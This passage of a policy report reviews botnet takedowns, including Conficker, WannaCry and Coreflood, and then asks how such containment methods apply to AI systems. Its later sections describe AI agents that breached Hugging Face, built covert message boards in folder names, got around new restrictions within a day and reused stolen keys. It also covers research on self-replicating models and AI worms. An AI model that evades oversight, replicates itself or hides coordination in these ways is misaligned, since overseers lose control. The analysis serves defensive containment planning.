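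Blocking still mattered for the machines running Conficker A and B, because they depended on the daily lists. There were several million of these machines, far more than had moved to C.

### What the author learned from the defenders

Conficker's author kept up with security research. Conficker B used MD6, a method for checking that data is genuine, which cryptographers had published eleven weeks earlier. When the cryptographers corrected a flaw in MD6, the author adopted the correction. Conficker B also avoided names connected to known researchers. The first version had downloaded a location file from an outside website. Researchers got that access cut off, so the author built the file into Conficker B's code.

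It is harder to tell how much the author learned from publications about Conficker itself. The February 16 version came four days after the group's public announcement, and The Rendon Group treats it as an apparent response to the blocking. But the author could have discovered the blocking without the announcement, by trying to register one of the names. Four days is also a short time to write and test new code, and the registrations had started weeks before the announcement.

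Members of the group worried about leaks. By late March at least 300 people were on the main mailing list, and some suspected that Conficker's author was reading it. The group also debated a paper by the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research organization, and asked for part of it to be removed. The original version discussed weaknesses in Conficker that someone else could have used to take over the botnet.

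Defenders also gained a lot from publication. SRI International, a research institute, released an analysis of the first two versions on February 4, before any of its staff had joined the group, and members passed it around. On March 30 Honeynet researchers worked out how to recognize a Conficker C infection across a network, and free scanning tools soon included the test. A rule against publishing anything would have kept the test from administrators two days before the deadline. Asking for one risky section to be removed was a better compromise, although the group had to debate this during the emergency because it had no rules ready.

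### What the group counted as success and failure

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. Nearly all thought it had succeeded in keeping the malware's author from controlling the botnet. They were equally clear that it had failed to clean the infected computers. Some called the cleanup an "absolute failure" or "complete failure", while others thought cleaning millions of machines had never been a realistic goal.

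The people making these claims were judging their own work, and they also reviewed the draft. Their first claim still holds up fairly well for Conficker A and B, because the group held the domain names and the study found no further lapse after March that let machines update. Their larger claim, that the group prevented a disaster, is much weaker. Conficker's author never made a determined attempt to get around the group's block, and may have lost interest, been frightened by the publicity or never planned anything bigger than spam. Some of those interviewed admitted that a determined author would have found a mistake to exploit.

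The evidence on cleaning infected machines is clearer. In October 2009 Shadowserver still counted about 7 million systems infected with Conficker. Conficker C fell from more than a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, but variants A and B hardly declined.

Members said they should have prepared for a long effort from the start. Most had full-time jobs, often did this work at night and on weekends, and burned out. Several thought a few paid staff, usually two or three, could have handled the daily checking. Splitting into smaller teams for tasks such as malware analysis and registration helped, and members wished they had done it sooner, although the teams didn't always tell each other what they were doing. The group kept its sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as neutral.

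The US government contributed little to the group directly, though it funded SRI's research. Members complained that officials took information from them and gave none back.

One member also believed that another botnet, Zeus, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker. Piscitello raises the same concern about future emergencies, because nobody had yet tested whether volunteers could handle two at once.

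### How one registration stopped WannaCry

WannaCry started spreading on May 12, 2017, using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to restore them. Two months earlier, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that the tool exploited, but again many computers did not have the fix.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, was supposed to be on vacation that week. Writing as MalwareTech in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recalled coming back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to reports of infections in hospitals across the country. Another researcher helped him get a copy of the malware. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a long, random-looking domain name that nobody had registered, so he registered it.

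This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such names in the previous year. He normally pointed a name at a sinkhole, collected data that could help warn victims, and then studied the malware to see whether the name could be used to stop it. In this case, registering the name stopped the malware immediately, though he did not know that yet.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to connect to that domain name. It shut itself down if the connection succeeded; otherwise, it encrypted files and looked for other computers to infect. Once Hutchins's server began answering, new copies worldwide shut down as soon as they started.

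Salim Neino, the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, told Congress that his team had found the domain name at around 10 a.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. in Britain) (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). The worm had been spreading for about six hours by then.

Hutchins took more than three hours after that to learn what he had done. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domain names. The colleague reported, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins then saw that a researcher at another firm had concluded that the registration prevented it, and he tested this himself. The malware did nothing when it could reach the domain, but it encrypted the test machine when he blocked the connection.

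Nobody has established why WannaCry made this check. The popular explanation is that its creators wanted a kill switch in case the worm spread out of control. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some researchers' test environments answer every lookup, even for names that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered name would be a sign that the malware was being studied. Grooten finds neither theory convincing, because the creators should have known that a researcher would soon register the name, and better methods were available for either purpose.

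Grooten also argues that if Hutchins hadn't registered the name, somebody else would have. That is probably true, but the worm was spreading so fast that even a few hours' delay would have left many more computers encrypted. The episode also shows that registering a name can affect other people's machines in ways the person doing it hasn't foreseen, since malware could easily have done what the colleague mistakenly reported.

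### Keeping the sinkhole running

The WannaCry sinkhole had to stay online because any infected machine that failed to reach it would go ahead with the encryption. Most botnet sinkholes lose only some data if they go offline for an hour.

Other people soon tried to knock the sinkhole offline. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes repeated floods of junk traffic, including some from Mirai, a botnet that had already disrupted several well-known websites. The company's servers were also close to capacity because it had sinkholed another large botnet the week before. Staff worked through the night, and companies including Cloudflare and Amazon offered backup.

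Well-meaning defenders were also a danger, because a network administrator who saw computers contacting an unfamiliar domain might reasonably block it, and blocking this one would have let WannaCry run. Kryptos Logic acknowledged that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain for a time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure that others did not mistake the sinkhole for a criminal server. It also used the company's data to warn British victims, while the FBI and Shadowserver warned victims in other countries.

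As MalwareTech warned the next day, the registration stopped only this version of the worm, and anyone could remove the check and release it again. Within about a day, new versions appeared that checked different domain names. Researchers registered those too, before the new versions could spread far. Kryptos Logic found it odd that whoever made them had kept a check at all. Such a simple fix held largely because WannaCry's authors seem to have more or less given up, whereas Conficker's author spent months adapting to the defenders.

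### How long it lasted

Estimates of how many computers WannaCry reached before the registration vary widely. The usual figure in news reports was 200,000. In May Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand, and in June Neino testified that it might have affected 1 to 2 million. All of these figures depend on data from a sinkhole that was set up after those infections happened.

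The later figures are measurements, but they count calls to the server, not computers. Neino reported 60 million blocked attempts in the first month. By December, according to Kryptos Logic's end-of-year *WannaCry* retrospective (2017), the total was about 900 million and growing by at least 100 million a month. An unknown share of these came from restarts and repeat infections. One hospital on the US East Coast produced about 275,000 attempts in two days in June, and Neino thought it very likely that the hospital still did not know it was infected.

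Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reported that WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak. The sinkhole itself may be part of the reason. A computer that WannaCry had encrypted needed repair, but one that the worm reached after the sinkhole's domain was registered seemed to work normally, so its owner had no reason to install the missing fix and it could keep being infected. Companies were also still using old copies of Windows to set up new machines, which could catch the worm before they had downloaded any updates.

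Somebody therefore had to keep the name registered and the server running for years, long after the public had lost interest. Kryptos Logic could do that for a single name, but the Conficker group needed dozens of registries to do it for thousands of names a day. Some country registries eventually said they would no longer block the names for Conficker C.

### Hutchins's arrest

In August 2017, less than three months after the outbreak, FBI agents arrested Hutchins in the United States on suspicion of creating and spreading Kronos, malware that steals banking passwords. Fortune (2017) reported that the charges included violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Some people suggested that he had put the kill switch into WannaCry to look like a hero. Grooten, who knows him, thought he was no more likely than anyone else to have done this, since registering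 such domain names was common practice and Hutchins was just the first to register this one.

He had written the malware, though many security researchers defended him and called the case flimsy. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reports that he pleaded guilty in April 2019 to conspiracy and to making, selling or advertising illegal wiretapping devices. On July 26 Judge Joseph Peter Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and one year of supervised release, saying that stopping WannaCry had been far more consequential than the two pieces of malware he admitted writing.

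While the case was pending, Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, warned in its retrospective that prosecutions over minor or alleged offenses would discourage "good Samaritans" from taking risks to help the public. His prosecution is poor evidence for that argument, because the charges concerned malware he had written years earlier and the judge counted the sinkhole in his favor.

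## Sending commands to machines that belong to other people

Unless malware checks signatures, it will obey whoever answers it, so the person running a sinkhole can often do much more than listen.

Interception means receiving traffic that was meant for the attacker. Intervening on someone else's computer means making it do or store something it otherwise wouldn't. A sinkhole normally only intercepts, but the distinction isn't always clear. The WannaCry sinkhole sent no commands, yet whether it answered determined whether a computer's files got encrypted. A reply should be judged by its effect on the machine, even if it doesn't look like a command.

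### Torpig: replying without giving orders

Torpig was malware that stole bank logins and other personal data and uploaded them every 20 minutes. It used a domain-generation algorithm, and its operators had not registered all the domain names it would use next. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe how their team at the University of California, Santa Barbara registered some of them first. From January 25, 2009, more than 180,000 infected machines reported to the researchers' server. Ten days later the operators sent out a new version that used different names.

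The researchers' server had to reply as the criminals' server would, because a Torpig machine that got no valid reply would try the next domain name on its list, which the criminals already held. The server could acknowledge the stolen data or send a configuration file, which told the malware which websites to target. The team only ever acknowledged the data. A blank configuration file might have cleared the list of targets, but the researchers could not predict what it would do to a critical computer, such as a hospital server.

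The researchers set themselves two rules, drawn from earlier legal and ethical work. They would minimize harm to the victims, and they would collect enough information to notify and help them. They had neither a court order nor the owners' consent. They encrypted the traffic they recorded and deleted each file from the rented servers after downloading it. They could stop replying at any time, but they could not undo receiving other people's secrets, including the contents of nearly 12 million web forms, so interception can be a serious intrusion even when it changes nothing on the victim's machine.

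It can also look like crime. The team had deliberately rented servers from companies known for ignoring complaints, but an abuse complaint still got one of its domain names temporarily suspended. The team carried on with a backup name.

Because the team was cautious, Torpig kept stealing data throughout the ten days, and the criminals then regained control of the machines. The data stolen in those ten days did go to people who would not misuse it. The researchers' caution still seems right, because they had no way of testing a blank file on 180,000 different computers.

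### EmoCrash: a change the owners made themselves

Emotet was malware that spread by email and installed other criminals' malware. In early February 2020, its developers overhauled it. *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020) recounts how the security firm Binary Defense had a countermeasure ready about 48 hours later. While installing itself, Emotet read a value from the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. If that value contained 832 bytes of filler, Emotet crashed. Quinn wrote a script that put the filler there in advance.

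The script changed the computer more than anything the Torpig team did, but it raised no legal difficulty because the owners ran it themselves. Binary Defense started distributing it privately on February 12, and each organization could decide whether to use it. An owner who regretted running it could delete the registry value.

The script caused compatibility problems on Windows 7, which the computer emergency team at the University of Frankfurt helped fix. If Binary Defense had somehow pushed the script onto infected machines, the same problems would have appeared on computers whose owners had never heard of the script. *For six months security researchers have secretly distributed an Emotet vaccine* (Cimpanu, 2020) reports that many security companies refuse to exploit bugs in malware because they fear accidentally damaging infected computers.

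EmoCrash worked for 182 days, until Emotet's developers removed the vulnerable code. But Emotet sent no spam for most of that time, and a full campaign was running for only about three weeks of it. The script protected only those who had installed it.

### Coreflood: a stop command with a court's approval

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. In April 2011 US authorities seized its five control servers and 29 domain names. Coreflood kept collecting data when its servers did not respond, so the seizure alone would not have protected the victims. According to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, a federal court let the government run substitute servers that answered infected computers with a command to stop the malware.

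The owners had not consented beforehand, but those the authorities identified could opt out. The court's permission covered only computers in the United States, and the department said officials would not look at anything stored on them. The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, so the server had to send it again after each restart.

Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still thought this was dangerous. In SC Magazine's *Coreflood-style takedowns may lead to trouble*, he objected that the government was running criminals' code, and that if the criminals had heard of the plan, they could have made the stop command delete files instead. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, replied that the people involved had tested the procedure thoroughly and that outside experts had reviewed it. Seizing the servers also made Palmer's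 scenario less likely, because the criminals could no longer send out a new version and so would have had to learn of the plan in advance.

HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, worried more about the precedent. Once the FBI controlled the servers, it could have done anything it wanted to the infected machines, and only the court order limited it to one command. Moore asked what would stop the FBI from using the same technique against political speech.

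The stop command seems to have worked. By the time the court extended its order, the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. That figure is based on signals from infected computers. A stopped copy of the malware presumably sends fewer signals, so some of the machines no longer counted may still have been infected. The victims included about 20 hospitals and health care companies, whose computers were the kind the Torpig team had worried about. One hospital network had 2,000 infected machines, and pausing the malware gave its staff time to investigate instead of rushing to prevent further theft.

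The authorities treated deleting Coreflood as a bigger step. The government warned that uninstalling it might have unexpected effects, according to Digital Trends. The FBI therefore got written consent from each victim before sending the uninstall command, as eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* describes. By June the FBI had removed Coreflood from some 19,000 computers, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011). An FBI agent admitted that getting consent from everyone would be very difficult.

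### Emotet: removal without asking

Ten years later, police removed malware from far more computers without asking the owners. In January 2021 an international operation took over Emotet's servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdiction with a file they had made. Infected computers, which appeared to number about 1.6 million worldwide, would then download the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

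It also contained code to uninstall Emotet three months later, on April 25. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file, suggested that the delay gave administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. Early reports put the date a month too early because the code counts months from zero, which suggests that specialists could also miss a side effect in such code.

The legal authority was less clear than in the Coreflood case. American officials stressed that foreign agents, not the FBI, had placed the file. Reports identified Germany's federal criminal police as responsible, and BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* mentions a debate over whether German law allowed it.

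On April 25 the uninstaller ran on roughly a million computers, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). It stopped Emotet from starting but left behind other malware that Emotet had installed. An owner who saw Emotet disappear might wrongly conclude that the computer was clean. Few owners would want to undo the removal, but they might want the traces of how the intruder got in, which are hard to recreate. Emotet reappeared in November 2021, according to the malware database Malpedia.

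When the FBI moved against another botnet, Kelihos, it ruled out sending any commands. Shostack + Friends Blog called this restriction fine on its face, but pointed out that it also prevented many kinds of cleanup. The same post gives a good reason for caution, which is that a tool Sony released to remove hidden software installed by its copy protection opened a large security hole.

### Welchia: a worm that patched computers

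In August 2003, the Welchia worm entered Windows computers without authorization from their owners or anyone else. It used the same flaw as Blaster, another worm spreading at the time. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix, restarted the computer and searched for more machines to infect.

The Welchia worm often did fix the computers it infected. But each copy searched for new targets by sending out large numbers of test messages, and many copies doing this at once clogged whole networks, which also affected computers that already had the fix. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004 but had no way to recall it sooner, and deleting it could not undo the unexpected restarts or days of congestion it had caused.

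The FBI's Coreflood server replied only to machines that contacted it, and the FBI could have switched it off in a moment. The Welchia worm selected its own targets and kept spreading regardless of what its author wanted. Techdirt's *FBI Hijacks Botnet, With Court Order* (2011) noted that experts had long warned about this kind of risk from "good samaritan" viruses.

### The case for letting private companies strike back

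Supporters of private "active defense", or hacking back, argue that governments are too slow and have too few people. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) cites analyst Tom Uren's view that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority criminal groups, while the US military and intelligence agencies focus on other threats. Private companies could plausibly pursue the groups that the government doesn't.

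Capacity is a strong argument for hacking back, but speed is a weaker one, because the best examples of fast private work did not require hacking back. Binary Defense built EmoCrash in two days, nearly a year before police took over Emotet's servers, without having to access anyone else's computer.

Hacking back also carries a high risk of hitting the wrong target. The servers that distributed Emotet were typically hacked websites whose owners didn't know they had been compromised, so a company that hacked back would have damaged other victims. Hugging Face would have faced the same problem in July 2026, when the agents attacking it were working partly from somebody else's hijacked application. IP addresses don't reliably identify machines either. The Torpig team saw 1.2 million addresses in ten days from about 183,000 machines.

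A counterattack can destroy the evidence that investigators need to identify the attacker, or prompt the attacker to do more damage. If it hits a foreign government's systems, it could also start a dispute between states that a company has neither the authority nor the information to manage. Careful planning reduces these risks, but it also removes much of the speed that was supposed to justify private action.

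### Where the proposals stand

One idea in the United States is to revive letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack a country's enemies. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed using them against foreign scam operations. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, which would have participants split the profits with the government, but Hardy describes it as going nowhere. *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reports that, in the same month, a Senate committee approved a pilot program for private-sector hacking.

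The White House went further on August 12, 2026, when President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that orders a program for private companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), the government must vet the companies and approve each operation, and a company must stop and report if it hits an American's system by mistake. Companies may also have to put up at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract. The memorandum gave officials until October 11 to write the operating procedures.

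Companies that join will still take legal risks. The program relies on the law enforcement exception in the US anti-hacking statute, and Hardy notes that no court has ruled on whether the exception covers a private company working for the government. Cooley adds that an American contract does not protect a company from the laws of the country where the target is.

Despite the talk of privateers, this is closer to contracting out police work than to letting victims strike back. It does not help a volunteer acting alone, and it covers only foreign criminal groups, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents.

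Germany has proposed giving more power to the police instead. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill sent to parliament in June, would let federal police redirect malicious traffic and delete or alter data on the systems an attack comes from, even without the owner's knowledge. The government accepts that this will affect some bystanders. Where possible, police would have to change only data connected with the attack, and they would have to reverse the changes afterwards if that is technically feasible and compatible with the operation's purpose. They would generally need a court order to break into a private system in a way that lets them collect data.

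### A test for outsiders

Anyone thinking of sending a command to somebody else's machine should be able to answer four questions:

1. Has the owner agreed to this particular change? Agreeing to receive a warning, or even to a temporary stop, is not agreeing to deletion.
2. If not, has a court or a law authorized this change, by this person, in the country where the machine is?
3. Can the sender stop the effect at once and restore the machine, including any evidence on it?
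4. Has anyone tested the command on the kinds of machines that will receive it, and does the sender know what else depends on them?

An outside researcher who answers no to both of the first two questions should stick to interception, even if the answers to the last two are good. Interception needs its own legal check because it can expose private data. The last two questions matter even when the owner has agreed, as the Windows 7 problem with EmoCrash showed. If the change is hard to reverse or untested, the sender should choose a smaller one, such as a temporary stop instead of an uninstall.

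This rule will sometimes forbid a researcher from sending a harmless command that would stop a theft in progress, even when the owners can't be reached and no court order is expected. Some people will lose money as a result. The alternative is to let each researcher decide alone which commands are harmless, and Welchia's author may well have thought that worm was harmless. The researcher can still test the command, write down its known effects and take it to the police, who can ask a court for permission to use it.

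## Whether botnet methods would work on an AI system

Defenders held back Conficker and WannaCry without breaking into anyone's computer. For outsiders to contain an AI system in a similar way, four things would have to be true:

1. The developer or operator cannot or will not act in time.
2. The system depends on a choke point that outsiders can lawfully reach.
3. Using that choke point does less harm than waiting.
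4. Neither the system nor whoever controls it will quickly find a way around.

All four were true of WannaCry. They were true of Conficker's early versions too, until the author changed the malware.

### When nobody in charge acts in time

OpenAI's staff left ExploitGym running after the June alert, which is good evidence that even a capable operator can fail to act. Other operators may be criminals or unidentified.

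Developers have since tried to respond faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a dangerous agent, responders must now pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and it presumably built the system with that incident in mind. The rule still addresses the mistake made in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run, because they now need a reason to let it continue.

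Outside intervention only makes sense if the operator would fail to act even after a clear warning, or if there isn't time to give one. OpenAI didn't connect its tests with the attack until July 20, and it blocked them the same day. Anyone who had made the connection earlier would probably have done the most good by telling OpenAI.

### What outsiders can lawfully reach

An agent working away from its own servers has to use many resources that belong to others. OpenAI found that, besides the public dataset, the storage account and the hijacked application on Modal, the July agents used temporary tunnels, paste sites (where anyone can post text) and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Somebody could have shut down each of these.

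Outsiders could rarely intervene directly. Anyone could register an unclaimed Conficker domain name, but a dataset or a cloud account already has an owner, so an outsider can only report it. Outsiders couldn't reach the agents' main message board at all because it was on a package server inside OpenAI's network.

The German wiki was easier to reach because visitors could edit it. A volunteer could have posted a note telling the agents to stop, and some might have obeyed, because language models often treat text they read as instructions. But the volunteer would have been sending a command to somebody else's system with no idea what hundreds of agents would do next. That fails the consent test for the same reasons as sending an untested command to infected computers. Saving copies of what the agents wrote would have been safer and probably more useful.

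### When closing something does more harm than waiting

Deleting a dataset that nobody else uses does very little harm if the owner saves the evidence first. The harm grows with the number of people who depend on what is deleted.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked at the most extreme measures. The paper assumes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity, and it considers what the United States could do alone at short notice. One option is to damage electronics by detonating nuclear weapons in space. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and buildings would still shield many machines. Other countries might mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack.

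Another option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks like the easiest part to attack, because 12 organizations run its central "root" servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find hospitals and banks online, while a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

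Vermeer also considers releasing special-purpose AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete the rogue AI. These tools don't exist yet, and they could also get out of control. A hunter/killer program would be a more capable version of the Welchia worm, with the same basic problem.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The paper excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so it doesn't show that containment is hopeless. It does give a good reason to look for narrow choke points, since the broadest ones would do enormous damage and might not stop the AI.

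### How quickly agents find another route

OpenAI's agents got around new restrictions in about a day, while Conficker's author needed weeks to respond to the defenders with a new version. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the agents' shared password from new tasks and restricted what they could send to the package server. By July 8, a day after testing resumed, agents had built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. METR found that more than 50 agents joined within hours of the first message, and about 1,200 eventually used it.

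Closing an account also does little if agents can still create new ones. On July 19, agents running a different model found an encrypted signing key that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, along with what they needed to decrypt it. The key let them create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to hide a program on the server.

Agents don't always recover so well. The attack on Hugging Face slowed sharply after many runs ended on July 12, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. One coordinating agent had given out about a tenth of the board's assignments, so losing it must have disrupted the attack. METR gives another explanation, that the attack had produced little to help the agents cheat on their test. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered. But ending the agents' runs, which an outsider can't do, looks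 more effective than closing their channels.

### Who can close what

An agent may need several things that somebody else controls, including a model interface key, the password a program sends with each request to a hosted model. The times in this table are rough estimates of how long whoever controls each one takes to shut it off after deciding to act. Reaching that decision often takes much longer.

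| Choke point | Who can close it, and how fast | Hosted model misbehaving for many users | Agent on rented machines | Worm with its own open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface keys | Model provider: minutes | Stops the model for each key's users | Stops an agent that has no other model | No effect |
| Cloud accounts | Hosting company: minutes to hours | Takes the model away from everyone | Stops the agent, unless it has machines elsewhere | Stops only copies on rented machines |
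| Payment | Bank, card company or crypto exchange: hours to days | No useful effect | Stops it when credit runs out | No effect, because it steals computing power |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them: minutes each, days for a large set | Limits what the model can reach | Closes the accounts it stole | Slows its spread |
| Domains | Registrar or registry: hours to weeks; anyone, within minutes, if the name is unclaimed | Little effect | Helps if the agent relies on a fixed name | Helps if the worm relies on a fixed name |
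| Message boards | Site owner: minutes, if the owner can make the site read-only | Disrupts cooperation between agents | Disrupts cooperation between agents | Little effect if copies contact each other directly |
| Model-hosting pages | Hosting site: minutes to hours | No effect | Matters only if the agent must download a model | Blocks new downloads, but not copying between machines |

### A hosted model misbehaving for many users

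The comparison with botnets is weakest when a developer serves a model from its own computers. If a model with thousands of customers started damaging their files, the developer would be known and could shut it off. Only the criminal behind the Conficker botnet could have commanded all of it, and nobody knew who that was.

The developer would probably pause the model or go back to an earlier version, since revoking keys customer by customer would take too long. A cloud company that rents servers to the developer could also cut the model off, but it would know much less than the developer would about who depended on the model. Freezing the developer's bank account would not help, because the servers would keep running until long after the damage was done.

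Outsiders can still help by noticing that many customers have the same problem, which each customer may have taken for a one-off error. Customers can also disconnect the model from their own files and accounts without waiting for the developer, but this contains the harm only for them.

A misbehaving model might install another model on a hacked server, and that model could keep running after the first was switched off. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked hosted models to break into a server and install an open-weight model there. The hosted models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. The researchers made the task fairly easy by telling the models where the server was, planting a simple weakness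 in it and giving it no defenses.

If a hosted model did this to a real server, revoking its key would not affect the open-weight model it had installed. The developer could use its records to identify the servers the hosted model had contacted, but only the servers' owners could clean them.

### An agent loose on rented machines

Botnet methods have the best chance when a group of agents is running on rented cloud machines with stolen credentials and whoever started it can't be found. This is because the agents depend on many services that belong to other people.

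A misbehaving AI system may not have a fixed command server. On the machines that agents hijacked at Hugging Face, a small program fetched a command file from a public dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Hugging Face owned both the machines and the site hosting the dataset, so it could have deleted the dataset or replaced the command file with a harmless one, which would have worked much like a sinkhole. An outsider could have read the dataset and reported it.

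Either step would have cut off the hijacked machines, but not the agents directing them. Those agents were using the board inside OpenAI, and they had other ways of reaching the internet. Hugging Face described the attacker's command channels as "self-migrating", meaning they moved from one public service to another.

The quickest remedy is to revoke the model key, but first somebody has to work out which model the agents are using. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one. Suspending the cloud account is more dependable because it works in both cases. But the account may belong to another victim, as it did on Modal, and suspending all of it could have punished that victim. Stopping only the hijacked application would have been fairer.

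Payment is harder to judge. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes how banks and payment companies ask for government identification, an address and a phone number, and flag the rapid transactions that agents tend to make. An agent could try to avoid these checks by paying in cryptocurrency, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes some cloud and model services already accept. But the agent would still need a computer to run on, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that administrators can shut down its servers whether or not it has a wallet.

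Stolen accounts make payment an even weaker control, because the agent is spending the victim's money and the victim may not notice until the bill arrives. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, under which a company would record who operates each agent, what it may spend and who can pause it. These checks would help with an agent that had escaped its limits while using its own operator's account, but much less with one using a stolen account.

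Stolen credentials spread quickly between agents. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board, so revoking one would still have left 13. A volunteer who had found the same dataset could have sent Hugging Face the whole list without special access, which might have slowed the attack before it reached the company's internal systems.

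Agents can replace a lost channel within a day, so closing channels one at a time is a poor strategy. It would be better to list everything the agents depend on, tell each owner privately, and ask them all to act at the same hour. But harm continues while everyone waits for the slowest owner, so anything the agents are using to do serious damage should be closed immediately, even if that warns them.

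### A worm that carries its own model

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to choose its attacks (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). If the worm takes over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it can install the model there. Less powerful infected machines send their queries to one that has the model.

In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Most attempts to break into a machine failed, but the copies continued to make new ones.

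A single Microsoft fix could block WannaCry, but this worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had, so fixing one flaw would block only one of its ways in. It could also read public warnings about flaws discovered after its model was trained, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

Every machine in the test had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and no security software was running, so the result of 20.4 machines out of 33 is not a forecast for a real company. However, the model dated from 2025, and open-weight models have improved since.

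Guan and colleagues call the controls available to model providers "structurally irrelevant" to a worm like this, and they are right about the design they tested, because it has no key to revoke and no bill to pay. Taking down the model's download page would not do much either. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the model straight from one machine to the next. In a smaller share, it downloaded the model from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this.

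Nobody can recall these copies, which matters more than it did with Conficker because a copy of this worm can keep choosing targets and planning attacks by itself, as long as it can reach a machine that runs the model. A Conficker machine that lost contact with its author could do little new. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous systems exist, governments would have to focus on restricting where people can run them. That is difficult when owners don't know the worm is running on their machines.

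Air and colleagues are right to warn that an agent spreading like this would have "no single off switch", but defenders don't necessarily need one. If each copy makes *r* new copies a day and survives for *T* days before somebody removes it, it makes *R* = *r* × *T* copies in its lifetime. The worm dies out if *R* stays below 1.

How quickly defenders would have to remove copies of the worm depends mostly on how easily it finds suitable machines. In one of the tests by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. In a separate test, the same model succeeded in about a third of its attempts. At those rates, a copy with unlimited targets would make about nine more a day, and defenders would have to remove each one within about 2.7 hours. If finding a suitable target took a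 full day each time, they would have about three days to remove each copy.

Even three days is less than the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for a company to detect an intrusion. But they think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into, and their tests skipped this step by giving the agent its targets. The calculation shows how much the speed of spread depends on that obstacle, but it can't be used to predict how fast a real worm would spread.

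For now, an AI worm may spread more slowly than an ordinary one, though it may adapt much faster. The worm built by Guan and colleagues took about five days to reach half of its small network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, whereas WannaCry spread around the world in hours. Faster hardware and better models will shorten the five days.

The worm's need for GPUs may also be a weakness. A network's owner could disconnect the GPU machines, or stop other machines from contacting them, and the copies on weaker machines would then be unable to plan attacks. This is only a possibility, because the main experiments ran the worm's model on a shared pool of GPUs and did not test what happens when GPUs run out. The worm can also switch to another GPU machine and retake a machine that has been cleaned, so the owner would have to cut off every GPU machine the worm can reach,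 including any outside the company.

### Where outsiders can act themselves

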